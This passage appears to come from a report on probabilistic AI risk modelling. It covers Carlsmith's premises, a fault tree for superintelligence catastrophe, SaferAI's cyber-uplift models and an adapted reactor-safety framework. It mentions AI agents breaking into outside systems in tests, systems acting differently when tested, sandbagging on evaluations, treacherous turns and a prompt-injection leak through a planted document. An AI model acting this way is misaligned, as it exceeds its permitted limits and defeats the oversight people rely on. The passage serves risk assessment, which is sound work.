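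Correlation between the inputs changes the mean of their product. If the inputs are either all high or all low, the product is 53% in half of the cases and almost zero in the other half, so the mean is 27%. This is the same situation as the dangerous-or-safe world described earlier. Real inputs are probably somewhere between independent and fully correlated. Carlsmith also sampled from ranges, and warned that this missed some of the correlations.

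Bates built many synthetic forecasts from his survey by combining different respondents' answers for different steps. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, and more than half were below 3%. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that researchers should try to find out which kind of world we are in instead of refining the average.

That advice is sensible, but 1.6% is the wrong figure for the risk. A commenter on *'Dissolving' AI Risk* objected to taking a geometric mean across possible worlds. Someone who can't tell which case in the table is real should take the arithmetic mean, here 4.7%, just as they would when forecasters hold rival theories. Mixing different people's answers also removes the correlations between steps, since a respondent who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the next.

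### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a narrower scenario. People build a "seed" AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans in all respects, gains the ability to dominate the world and then causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions meet at AND gates at the top of the tree:

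- such a superintelligence is possible;
- somebody creates the seed AI;
- containment fails;
- people fail to make the AI's goals safe;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

The top of the tree is thus as much a chain of requirements as Carlsmith's list. The alternatives come lower down, at OR gates. For instance, an attempt to make the goals safe can fail in five ways: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is wrong, the programmers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought rigorous figures would need much more research. If each of the five had a 2% chance, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

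1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

An analyst who had thought of only one route would have estimated the risk at 2%, so a model that leaves out routes underestimates the risk. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure, although it raises the chance that every requirement in a chain is met. If a reckless race between companies caused either all five failures or none of them, the chance of at least one would be just 2%.

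Adding routes to unsafe goals can raise the probability of catastrophe only up to a limit, because the top gates still require everything else to go wrong. If containment fails in one case in ten, the probability can't exceed 10%, however many routes there are to unsafe goals.

The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than the input probabilities. Barrett and Baum marked two gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one good safety measure would be enough or several must all work. Suppose each of two measures has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the other. If one is enough, the AI is unsafe only when both fail, which has a 9% chance. If both are necessary, the AI is unsafe when at least one fails, which has a 51% chance. An analyst who finds the two structures equally plausible should average these and estimate 30%. Carlsmith and Soares had a similar disagreement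 over whether survival needs one thing to go right or several.

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) later used the tree to represent a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to strike. Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to reveal them before it learns to hide them, because keeping up a set of lies is difficult. He is also more hopeful that people can give an AI good values, and that an AI with bad values might come to adopt better ones. These three points correspond to three of the six conditions, and the paper sets the other three to 100% for convenience. It describes its inputs as illustrative.

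The order of averaging matters in such a dispute. Suppose a pessimist gives each of the three conditions a probability of 90% and an optimist gives each 30% (these figures are also invented). Multiplying each person's answers gives 73% and 2.7%, which average 38%. Averaging their answers to each condition first gives 60% three times, and a product of only 22%, because it mixes two coherent views into one that neither person holds. Anyone who multiplies a group's median answers, as in the superforecasters' column above, risks the same mistake.

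The tree also includes measures such as review boards, safety research and confinement, linked to the events they might prevent. Jackson and colleagues write that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for prioritizing safety measures or comparing policies. Carlsmith's premises have this problem because he set aside the question of which interventions would help. Barrett and Baum's tree comes closer to answering that question if someone supplies the numbers it needs.

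### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The evidence since then bears most clearly on the timing premise, and Carlsmith's 65% for it now looks too low. AI has improved faster than participants in the 2022 tournament expected. If AI that outperforms nearly all professionals arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050, twenty years before Carlsmith's deadline, and his test is easier to meet.

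The incentives premise has also become more likely. Carlsmith doubted it mainly because companies might get by with collections of narrow tools that do not plan. Companies now build and sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, which suggests that planning is as useful as he expected. But the two premises together can raise his original 5% to at most 9.9%, unless they also affect the later premises, which they may well do. Soares would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070, because people would have more time to prepare.

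The main new evidence on the alignment premise is the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computer systems. These incidents support the premise because they show that developers can build a useful system and still fail to keep it within its limits. They should raise the premise's probability only modestly, however, because breaking rules to complete a task is not the same as seeking power for later use, and Carlsmith already expected failures of this kind before any larger one. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against the premise, because a system that can detect whether it is in training or in use can behave differently in the two. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition that some systems will have this ability.

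The same incidents slightly raise the probability of the damage premise, though they cost far less than a trillion dollars. They are weak evidence about disempowerment, the premise on which reviewers differ widely, because people regained control each time and the agents were far less capable than the systems the premise concerns. No experiment can settle the catastrophe premise, because it is partly about values.

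Much of the new evidence may therefore change few minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, in which progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes. The worried group cared most about results in alignment research. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The 2026 incidents come closer to such demonstrations than anything available when Carlsmith wrote.

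## From test scores to expected damage: a model of AI-assisted cyber attacks

Carlsmith had no past AI takeovers to count, so he had to estimate all six of his probabilities by judgement. Cyber attacks happen every day, so an analyst can count some of them before estimating how much AI adds. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. (This is Steve Barrett of SaferAI, not the co-author of the false-alarm model.) *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack and expresses the result as expected damage in dollars a year.

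AI companies usually test whether a system has a dangerous skill and add safeguards once its score passes a threshold. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such a score is only an input to a risk model. The score does not measure who would use the skill, against whom, or how much harm would follow.

### Four factors

SaferAI's models all multiply the same four factors:

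expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is

50 × 4 × 5% × $2m = $20m a year.

Now AI draws ten more groups into the business, gives each group time for a fifth attempt, and raises the success rate to 8%:

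60 × 5 × 8% × $2m = $48m a year.

The increase due to AI, called uplift, is 2.4-fold, although no single factor rose by more than 60%. Murray and colleagues compare logarithms to work out how much each factor contributed. The higher success rate accounts for 54% of the increase, the extra attempts for 25% and the extra groups for 21%.

### Choosing the attacks and splitting them into steps

There are 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. SaferAI narrowed them to nine, favouring common, realistic attacks in which it expected AI to help.

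| Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing emails, then a changed account number on a real invoice |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords, then extortion |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a bank's or company's servers with traffic |
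| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a large company |
| Leading state-level hacking unit | Power cuts at a regional electricity company |
| Leading state-level hacking unit | Power cuts at an electricity company serving several states |
| Top unit of a leading cyber power | Theft of designs from an aerospace contractor |

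The models then break each attack into a sequence of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack, so an AND gate joins the steps. Attackers can do some steps in several ways. If they can try every method, an OR gate joins the methods. If trying one rules out the rest, for example because a second attempt would expose the attackers, the models use a "choice" gate, which counts only the method the attackers pick.

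### The baseline without AI

The fullest example is ransomware against smaller companies. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, and these attackers also steal data and threaten to publish it. SaferAI estimated that 10 groups do this, with a range of 1 to 40. It started from an assumed 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from larger gangs, and assumed that about 200 of them are ten-person groups. It then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of these both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those that do both get in through a software flaw.

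The second 40% is the most doubtful of these figures. Other sources report that 83% to 96% of ransomware attacks involve stolen data, though some of those attackers no longer encrypt anything. A share of 90% would double the count to 21 groups.

SaferAI estimated that a group of ten has enough staff for about 150 attempts a year, while historical records suggested 350. It chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. It did not use a report of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 attempts a year for each of the roughly 3,000 people it assumed were working as affiliates. The 493 million probably includes every phishing email or automated scan.

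The next table gives the baseline chance of each step for which SaferAI sought estimates of uplift.

| Step | Chance of success | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through a flaw in a public website or device | 60% | 60% |
| Run the attackers' own code | 50% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 14% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 11% |
| Get the victim to pay | about 30% | 3% |

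Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore encrypt about 220 companies' files a year, or 22 per group, and collect about 65 ransoms. SaferAI did not seek uplift estimates for steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, and any such steps would lower these totals a little. The records SaferAI found suggest three or four successful break-ins per person per year, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten, so the baseline is at least the right order of magnitude.

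An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers would notice gross errors, but they are less likely to question a plausible guess such as the 700 affiliates. SaferAI admits that showing reviewers a finished model may bias their opinions towards it.

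### From a benchmark to a probability

Nobody has measured how much a given AI system helps a ransomware group. SaferAI therefore used two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems) as indirect evidence. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and SaferAI ranked these by difficulty with the help of a language model.

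SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the model of ransomware against smaller companies. Each expert estimated ten factors five times, each time for a different benchmark task. They assumed that the task was the hardest an AI system could solve more than nine times in ten, and that the attackers had full use of that system. Each of the 50 estimates consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. After a discussion led by superforecasters, the experts answered again, as in a Delphi study.

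The experts agreed that a system limited to the easier tasks would hardly help an attacker with the first step, getting in. The harder tasks involve exploiting the kind of flaw that makes entry possible, so a system that solved them could bring the chance of getting in close to 100%.

The experts disagreed more about the number of groups. Some argued that the main obstacle for a new group is not technical. For example, LockBit, once the leading ransomware gang, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. Estimates of quantities, such as attackers or damage, generally varied far more than estimates of probabilities, and the spread grew as the tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task.

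### Language models in place of experts

Experts need weeks or months to complete one model, and all nine require thousands of estimates. For the other eight models, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and told it to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

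SaferAI also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model that the nine humans had worked on. The simulated estimates of probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

Estimates can therefore agree closely on probabilities and still differ widely on damage. If two of the quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 11. The agreement on probabilities is also less impressive than it looks, because four of the six steps in the table start at 60% or more and can't rise much further.

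The simulated experts sometimes expected less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, but their agreement adds little evidence because all five are the same language model.

### Combining the estimates

SaferAI joins the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. The benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the factors below. Entering a new score changes every factor that depends on it. For a score B and steps s₁, s₂ and so on, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

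P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × …

These are conditional probabilities, like those in Hellman's four steps.

A Monte Carlo simulation then turns the ranges into a distribution of yearly damage. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. A pessimist's estimate for one factor is therefore multiplied only by the same pessimist's estimates for the others. Bates lost this connection by combining different people's answers to Carlsmith's premises.

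The models still don't link the number of attackers to their success rate, although more criminals will presumably attempt an attack that is more likely to work. Suppose there are equal chances of 50 groups with a 5% success rate and 150 groups with a 15% rate. With one attempt per group, the average number of successes is 12.5, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 10.

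### What the models found

SaferAI calculated the risk at two levels of AI capability. One represents the best systems of October 2025, and the other represents a system that can solve even the hardest of the chosen tasks. SaferAI presents the exact figures as illustrations and advises against using them for decisions.

In seven of the nine scenarios, 2025 AI systems raised the expected damage above the baseline. This is not very surprising, since SaferAI had picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase. No single factor was the largest contributor in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the largest in any of them. The simulated experts' rationale was that more attempts would attract police attention and require more infrastructure. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

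For ransomware against smaller companies, the human experts' distribution was so lopsided that more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean. Its tail became heavier as the assumed capability rose.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the decrease, however, comes from the way the method handles ranges. For a quantity with lower limit a, most likely value m and upper limit b, it takes the mean to be

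(a + 4m + b)/6.

Suppose the number of ransomware groups ranges from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, which gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert estimates that AI will raise the most likely number to 11, but gives a range of only 5 to 17, the mean falls to 11. The model then shows fewer attackers even though the most likely number rose. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetric.

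SaferAI suggests using the results to rank priorities rather than to predict losses. But narrow ranges can also change the ranking, because they lower the estimate most where the baseline is most lopsided.

### Does a test score predict success against a defended network?

An AI system's mistakes have little consequence on a benchmark, but a failed attempt in a company's network may set off an alarm. SaferAI's experts disagreed about how much this matters when attackers try to spread from one machine to others. Some thought that a system able to solve long, difficult puzzles could automate hours of skilled work, while others pointed out that trial and error gets intruders noticed. Adam Swanda, a co-author of the cyber study, had earlier co-written a paper titled *LLM cyber evaluations don't capture real-world risk*.

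Phishing had the largest estimated uplift in 2025, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The estimate depends on the assumption that a system good at hacking puzzles is equally good at writing persuasive emails. The human experts doubted a similar assumption about ransom negotiations, because companies now train their systems heavily on technical tasks.

The translation of scores into capability levels is also rough. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI used came from an OpenAI coding agent that found five of the flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. SaferAI added the ranks to get 113, then found the largest n for which 1 + 2 + … + n does not exceed 113, which is 14. In the models, the agent therefore counts as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved two of those 14 and three harder ones, with three tries at each task.

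The human experts had considered fewer tasks, so SaferAI needed to use the hardest of those tasks with a rank of 14 or less. It chose one that the text ranks 13th but the study's own list ranks 16th. According to the list, SaferAI should have chosen the task ranked third, which would have lowered the human estimate for 2025 systems.

Better benchmarks would mostly improve the estimates of the probability of success, which cannot exceed 100%. The five technical steps in the ransomware table now all succeed in 11% of attempts, so if AI made every step certain, break-ins per attempt would rise about ninefold. Any larger increase in break-ins has to come from more groups or more attempts, which depend on policing, reputation and greed as well as technical skill. The experts disagreed most about quantities of this kind, and hacking benchmarks provide the least information about them.

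The models assume that attackers can get round an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't use AI to improve their own protection. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage. SaferAI justifies the second by saying it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be right for the first year or two, but if defenders then catch up, the estimate for much more capable systems will be too pessimistic.

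In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations, which shows that such systems can get past some real defences. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of failed attempts, which these incidents don't provide. Records of criminal attacks also lack this count, because attackers rarely publicise their failures.

Some of the predictions can be tested. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. If no rise appeared, that would count against the model, but a rise would be harder to interpret because AI systems and criminal tactics are changing at the same time. SaferAI also hopes to publish predictions before controlled experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, which would be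 a clearer test.

### When the benchmark is full

SaferAI's method requires benchmarks on which the best systems still score well below the maximum, but scores on Cybench were rising quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of a slightly smaller set by October 2025. If scores kept rising at the pace of February to October 2025, AI systems would solve the whole benchmark by about August 2026.

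Once a system solves the benchmark's hardest task, the mapping gives every stronger system the same estimated risk, even one that is far more dangerous. If the experts' answers are right, that estimate is a minimum for those systems. Extending the mapping requires harder tasks and another round of questions for the experts.

The published figures for current AI are out of date for the systems of 2026, because they describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an OpenAI agent running o3. Entering a new score is easy because the experts have already answered questions about harder tasks, but the other inputs also go out of date. For example, the average ransom collected by LockBit's affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the gang. A sixfold fall in damage per attack would cancel a sixfold uplift from AI. The baseline will also become harder to update, because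 once attackers commonly use AI, crime statistics can't show what would have happened without it.

### From frequent losses to a global catastrophe

SaferAI's yearly figure is an expected loss, so frequent small losses and a rare disaster can produce the same number. The ranges around it show uncertainty about the average damage, not the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues say that this approach probably understates the risk when damage is heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling extreme events separately. They also note that simply adding up the models doesn't give total cyber risk. The ransomware example covers 10 of an assumed 700 affiliates.

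The largest of the nine attacks cuts power to about a million customers. The attackers want to cause billions of dollars in losses without provoking clear retaliation. If they misjudged the risk of retaliation and started a war between nuclear-armed states, a global catastrophe could follow, but the model stops at the economic damage.

SaferAI also intends the method to cover biological weapons and loss of control over AI. For biological attacks, the same formula can give a yearly rate of global catastrophe. Suppose 20 groups each make one attempt every 20 years, and one attempt in 1,000 causes a global catastrophe. The rate is then 20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year. These inputs are invented, and estimates of the real values would be hard to refine. No such catastrophe has happened, which sets an upper limit on the rate, as with nuclear war, but doesn't show whether the rate is 0.1%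 or 0.001% a year. If each of the three factors could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

For loss of control, there are no criminal groups to count and no baseline without AI, so the analyst has to judge each step, as Carlsmith did. One error could also affect all the steps, because if an AI system deliberately does badly on tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate that depends on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that in a more detailed network, the chance of this would outweigh every other input.

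Touzet and colleagues studied five fields in which failures can be disastrous or very expensive: nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. An engineer can sometimes guarantee that a valve will close when the power fails, because people designed it and know how it works. Nobody can give a comparable guarantee for today's AI systems, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that engineers can inspect. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into systems that developers can prove are safe.

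## Adapting reactor safety analysis to AI systems

SaferAI's cyber models cover nine attacks the modellers picked in advance, so they can't reveal a danger nobody thought to include. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment start instead with a systematic search for hazards. Their framework is for developers, outside evaluators and regulators who have to assess a particular AI system.

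Wisakanto and colleagues kept the event trees and fault trees of reactor analysis but had to give up its first step, dividing a system into parts with known failure rates. An engineer can analyse a power grid this way, by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into such parts. Its behaviour also changes when developers retrain it, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the job to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

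### Where to look for hazards

Assessors search through four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | what the system can do | planning, managing its own data |
| Domain knowledge | what it knows | software flaws, biology, human psychology |
| Affordances | what its surroundings allow it to do | internet access, control of a company's accounts |
| Impact domains | where the harm ends up | privacy, infrastructure, ecosystems |

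Each category divides into groups, then into single aspects, and finally into clusters of hazards and individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for full coverage only at the upper levels. The individual hazards are examples, and assessors have to add others that fit the particular system.

For each aspect, the assessors imagine it as strong as it could plausibly be while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm could result. They also look for harm a system could do by being good at something, such as finding software flaws for a criminal, or by being bad at something, such as following safety rules. The worst cases may combine the two, as when a system plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plans.

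In the more thorough versions of the assessment, assessors then examine pairs of aspects. Thirty aspects form 435 pairs, which a patient team could check, but they also form 4,060 groups of three. Some dangers arise only when three aspects combine. The paper gives the example of a system with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network, which could plan attacks that would be impossible if any of the three were missing. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore advise drawing such combinations from known or imagined threats instead of checking every group of three.

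All this makes the search broad but shallow. They defend this choice by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That preference is sensible if overlooked hazards are the main worry, although the assessors can still find only the hazards they can imagine.

### One hazard, traced in both directions

Wisakanto and colleagues follow one hazard from start to finish in an AI assistant that searches a store of documents before it answers.

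1. The assistant can add outside documents to its own store.
2. Someone slips in a document that contains hidden instructions.
3. The assistant processes the document and files it.
4. Later, an ordinary question leads the assistant to retrieve the document and follow the instructions.
5. It sends confidential data to an outsider.
6. People lose their privacy.

Assessors build an event tree by working forwards from the first step, and may find other outcomes, such as the same document making the assistant give false answers without leaking anything. To build a fault tree, they work backwards from the leak, and may find other causes, such as a stolen password or a careless employee. Someone who built only the event tree might recommend screening every new document and wrongly believe that this would prevent all leaks.

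The example stops there, without a likelihood or a severity. For illustration, suppose that someone plants such a document in a given year with a probability of 10%, that the assistant files it half the time, that it later obeys the instructions in 20% of those cases, and that the data get past the company's other controls in 10%. The chance of a leak is then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000 a year.

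### Bands in place of exact probabilities

The assessors report a probability such as one in 1,000 as one of nine likelihood levels, which range from less than one in a trillion to more than one in ten. They also choose one of six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A standard table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the planted document could lead to both a small leak and a large one, the assessors choose a separate pair for each.

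The seven middle levels of likelihood cover eleven powers of ten, so on average each spans a factor of nearly 40. An assessor's estimate can be several times too high or too low and still fall in the right level, which is about as much precision as the evidence allows. But if each of the four inputs above could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction, which is more than an average level spans.

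When members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework keeps the highest estimate that someone can justify. If three assessors estimate 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the team reports 20%, provided that the third has a good argument. This protects against complacency, but larger teams will tend to report higher risks.

The other rule can understate risk because the final report card gives only the highest risk level of any scenario in each group, regardless of how many scenarios there are. A hundred independent scenarios that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the same harm add up to a chance of about 1%, yet the card shows the level for one in 10,000. A careful reader could notice this from a separate table that counts the scenarios at each level, but a regulator who reads only the card would miss it.

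Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. The framework was released with an early test version of its workbook. Experts from other high-risk fields who reviewed it liked how it splits up scenarios and asked for preliminary exercises to train assessors in judging probabilities. Such training would be useful because the bands only make a poor guess easier to express.

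### Inventing scenarios for underwriters

Under the US terrorism insurance programme, insurers must estimate what they would have to pay for detailed fictional attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta at a stated time and street corner. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent version of this exercise for AI. One team writes detailed scenarios, including the points at which someone could have stopped the disaster. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often each scenario would occur and how much it would cost. The organiser publishes the scenario with a revised estimate of the total risk, and the writers then start another.

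The authors want to counter what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. Their model divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. In each group, disasters arrive at random at a constant average rate λ, and each causes a loss of random size with an average of ξ. The expected yearly loss that people can know about is

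λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂,

where 1 stands for disasters that have happened and 2 for imagined ones. An analyst who never writes scenarios will still notice some of the imagined disasters. If that analyst picks up a fraction π of the risk from them, the estimate is too low by

(1 − π) λ₂ξ₂.

Suppose, with invented figures, that known kinds of AI accident happen once every two years and cost $100 million each, or $50 million a year on average. An imagined kind would happen once a century and cost $20 billion, or $200 million a year on average. The full estimate is $250 million a year. An analyst who counts only a quarter of the imagined risk gets $100 million, which is $150 million too low. Including the imagined kind changes the spread even more than the average. If every accident of a given kind costs the same, the standard deviation of yearly losses rises from about $70 million for the known kind alone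 to $2 billion for both together.

But the shortfall is measured against the underwriters' own figures. If the imagined disaster really happens once in a thousand years, the true total is $70 million, and the analyst who said $100 million is much closer than the underwriters who said $250 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses, but their basic model assumes that these errors average zero. Under that assumption, writing scenarios must improve the average estimate.

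The precedent from terrorism insurance also supports only half of the proposal. Insurers in that programme mainly estimate the losses an attack would cause, which they can do because they know what buildings and medical care cost. Under the new proposal they would also have to estimate frequency, which most analysts of nuclear war have failed to do.

### Keeping the storytellers away from the probabilities

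A frightening story can make an unlikely event seem probable. Carpenter and colleagues consider what would happen if an exaggerated scenario pushed the estimated risk over a "red line", at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to dilute the mistake. Their main protection is to have one group write the scenarios and another estimate how likely they are.

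Separation helps only if the underwriters are sceptical. The part of the model that deals with exaggeration assumes that underwriters make smaller errors about the frequency of larger calamities. The opposite seems more plausible, because insurers have records of many small fires but none of a world war fought with AI.

### Harms that stay off the list

Each new scenario adds a previously unimagined disaster to the estimate. The model cannot measure the risk from those that remain unimagined. Kaplan and Garrick would have put these in a row labelled "other" and given it a probability. Carpenter and colleagues give them no number, which avoids false precision but means that their total covers only the harms people have thought of.

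They warn that an analyst who has worked through a hundred scenarios may feel that few dangers are left to find, while one who has written none may fear the unknown more and be closer to the truth. The organiser could track how often new rounds produce a new kind of harm, but a low rate would show only that these writers were running out of ideas, and many dangers might still be missing from their scenarios.

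An AI system trying to cause harm could also read the published scenarios and choose one that isn't listed, since people would be prepared for those on the list. Publishing the list would then make unlisted harms more likely. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would also hide them from people who could help prevent the harm.

Under the model's stopping rule, another round is worthwhile as long as its benefits (better estimates, ideas for prevention, options for later) outweigh the effort of writing and quantifying one more scenario. But if new kinds of risk keep appearing, the best policy may be never to stop.

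### When the analysis itself is wrong

A complete list of hazards would still leave the possibility that the analysis contains a mistake. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a correction for this kind of model error. If an analysis gives a risk of p, has a probability e of being wrong, and the risk would be q if it were wrong, the overall risk is

(1 − e) × p + e × q.

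Suppose an analysis says one in 100,000, has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1%. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00011,

or about one in 9,000. More than 90% of it comes from the chance of a mistake. The next table keeps both figures at 1% and changes only the answer that the analysis gives.

| Stated risk | Risk after the correction |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 920 |
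| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

The correction hardly changes the estimate for the largest risk, but it replaces the estimate for the smallest. More work on the original calculation of the smallest risk would make no difference unless it also made a mistake less likely.

The chance that a safety analysis is wrong makes it hard to apply very low risk thresholds, levels of estimated risk above which an activity may not proceed. If a regulator allowed an AI system only when the risk of catastrophe was below one in a million, and the risk would be 1% if the safety analysis were wrong, the analysis would need less than a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. Few analyses deserve that much trust, and the NRC stopped trusting the Reactor Safety Study's overall figure within four years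 of publishing it.

Aviation does use such thresholds. Wisakanto and colleagues cite requirements that a catastrophic failure be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft fly so much that a large error in the analysis would soon show. In a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, a true rate of one in a million would cause about ten such failures a year instead of one a century. There would be no such warning of an error in the estimate for an AI catastrophe, so the lowest levels on the framework's likelihood scale are hard to justify unless the scenario would be almost impossible anyway.

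The correction has a weakness, since e and q are also judgements. Raising both to 10% makes the overall risk at least 1%, whatever the analysis found. The correction can also lower an estimate. If an analysis gives a 20% risk of catastrophe but has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong, the corrected figure is 14%. Allowing for model error moves every estimate towards what the analyst would have believed without the analysis, so it is a reason to distrust very high figures as well as very low ones.

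### What the law and the companies require

The European Union's Code of Practice, which accompanies its AI Act, applies to companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. According to Jackson and colleagues, companies that sign it must model and estimate the "systemic" risks of those models, using state-of-the-art methods. The code does not define these methods, and experts disagree about what they are.

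California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is more specific about harm. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, developers must assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish their assessments and the measures they take in response. These thresholds are far lower than the others used to define catastrophe in AI risk studies. Carlsmith's damage premise, for example, requires $1 trillion in damage.

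A limit on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve needs both a level of harm and a maximum probability of exceeding it, but SB 53 sets only the level of harm. Two developers could therefore face the same one-in-500 chance of a billion-dollar disaster, reach opposite conclusions about whether that risk is acceptable, and explain their reasoning in published assessments.

The companies' own safety frameworks mostly lack numbers too. They use phrases like "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons to describe the abilities that would trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or tighter security. Jackson and colleagues think this phrase identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. One evaluator might consider a 20% increase in an attacker's chance of success meaningful, while another might wait for a tenfold increase. A company that interprets its own wording has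 a commercial reason to choose the higher threshold.

### A probability that triggers a pause

Jackson and several co-authors have proposed a way to quantify such thresholds for cyber attacks. Like SaferAI, they use a Bayesian network, but theirs includes defences and models the conditions that determine whether the harm crosses a limit, rather than following one attack step by step.

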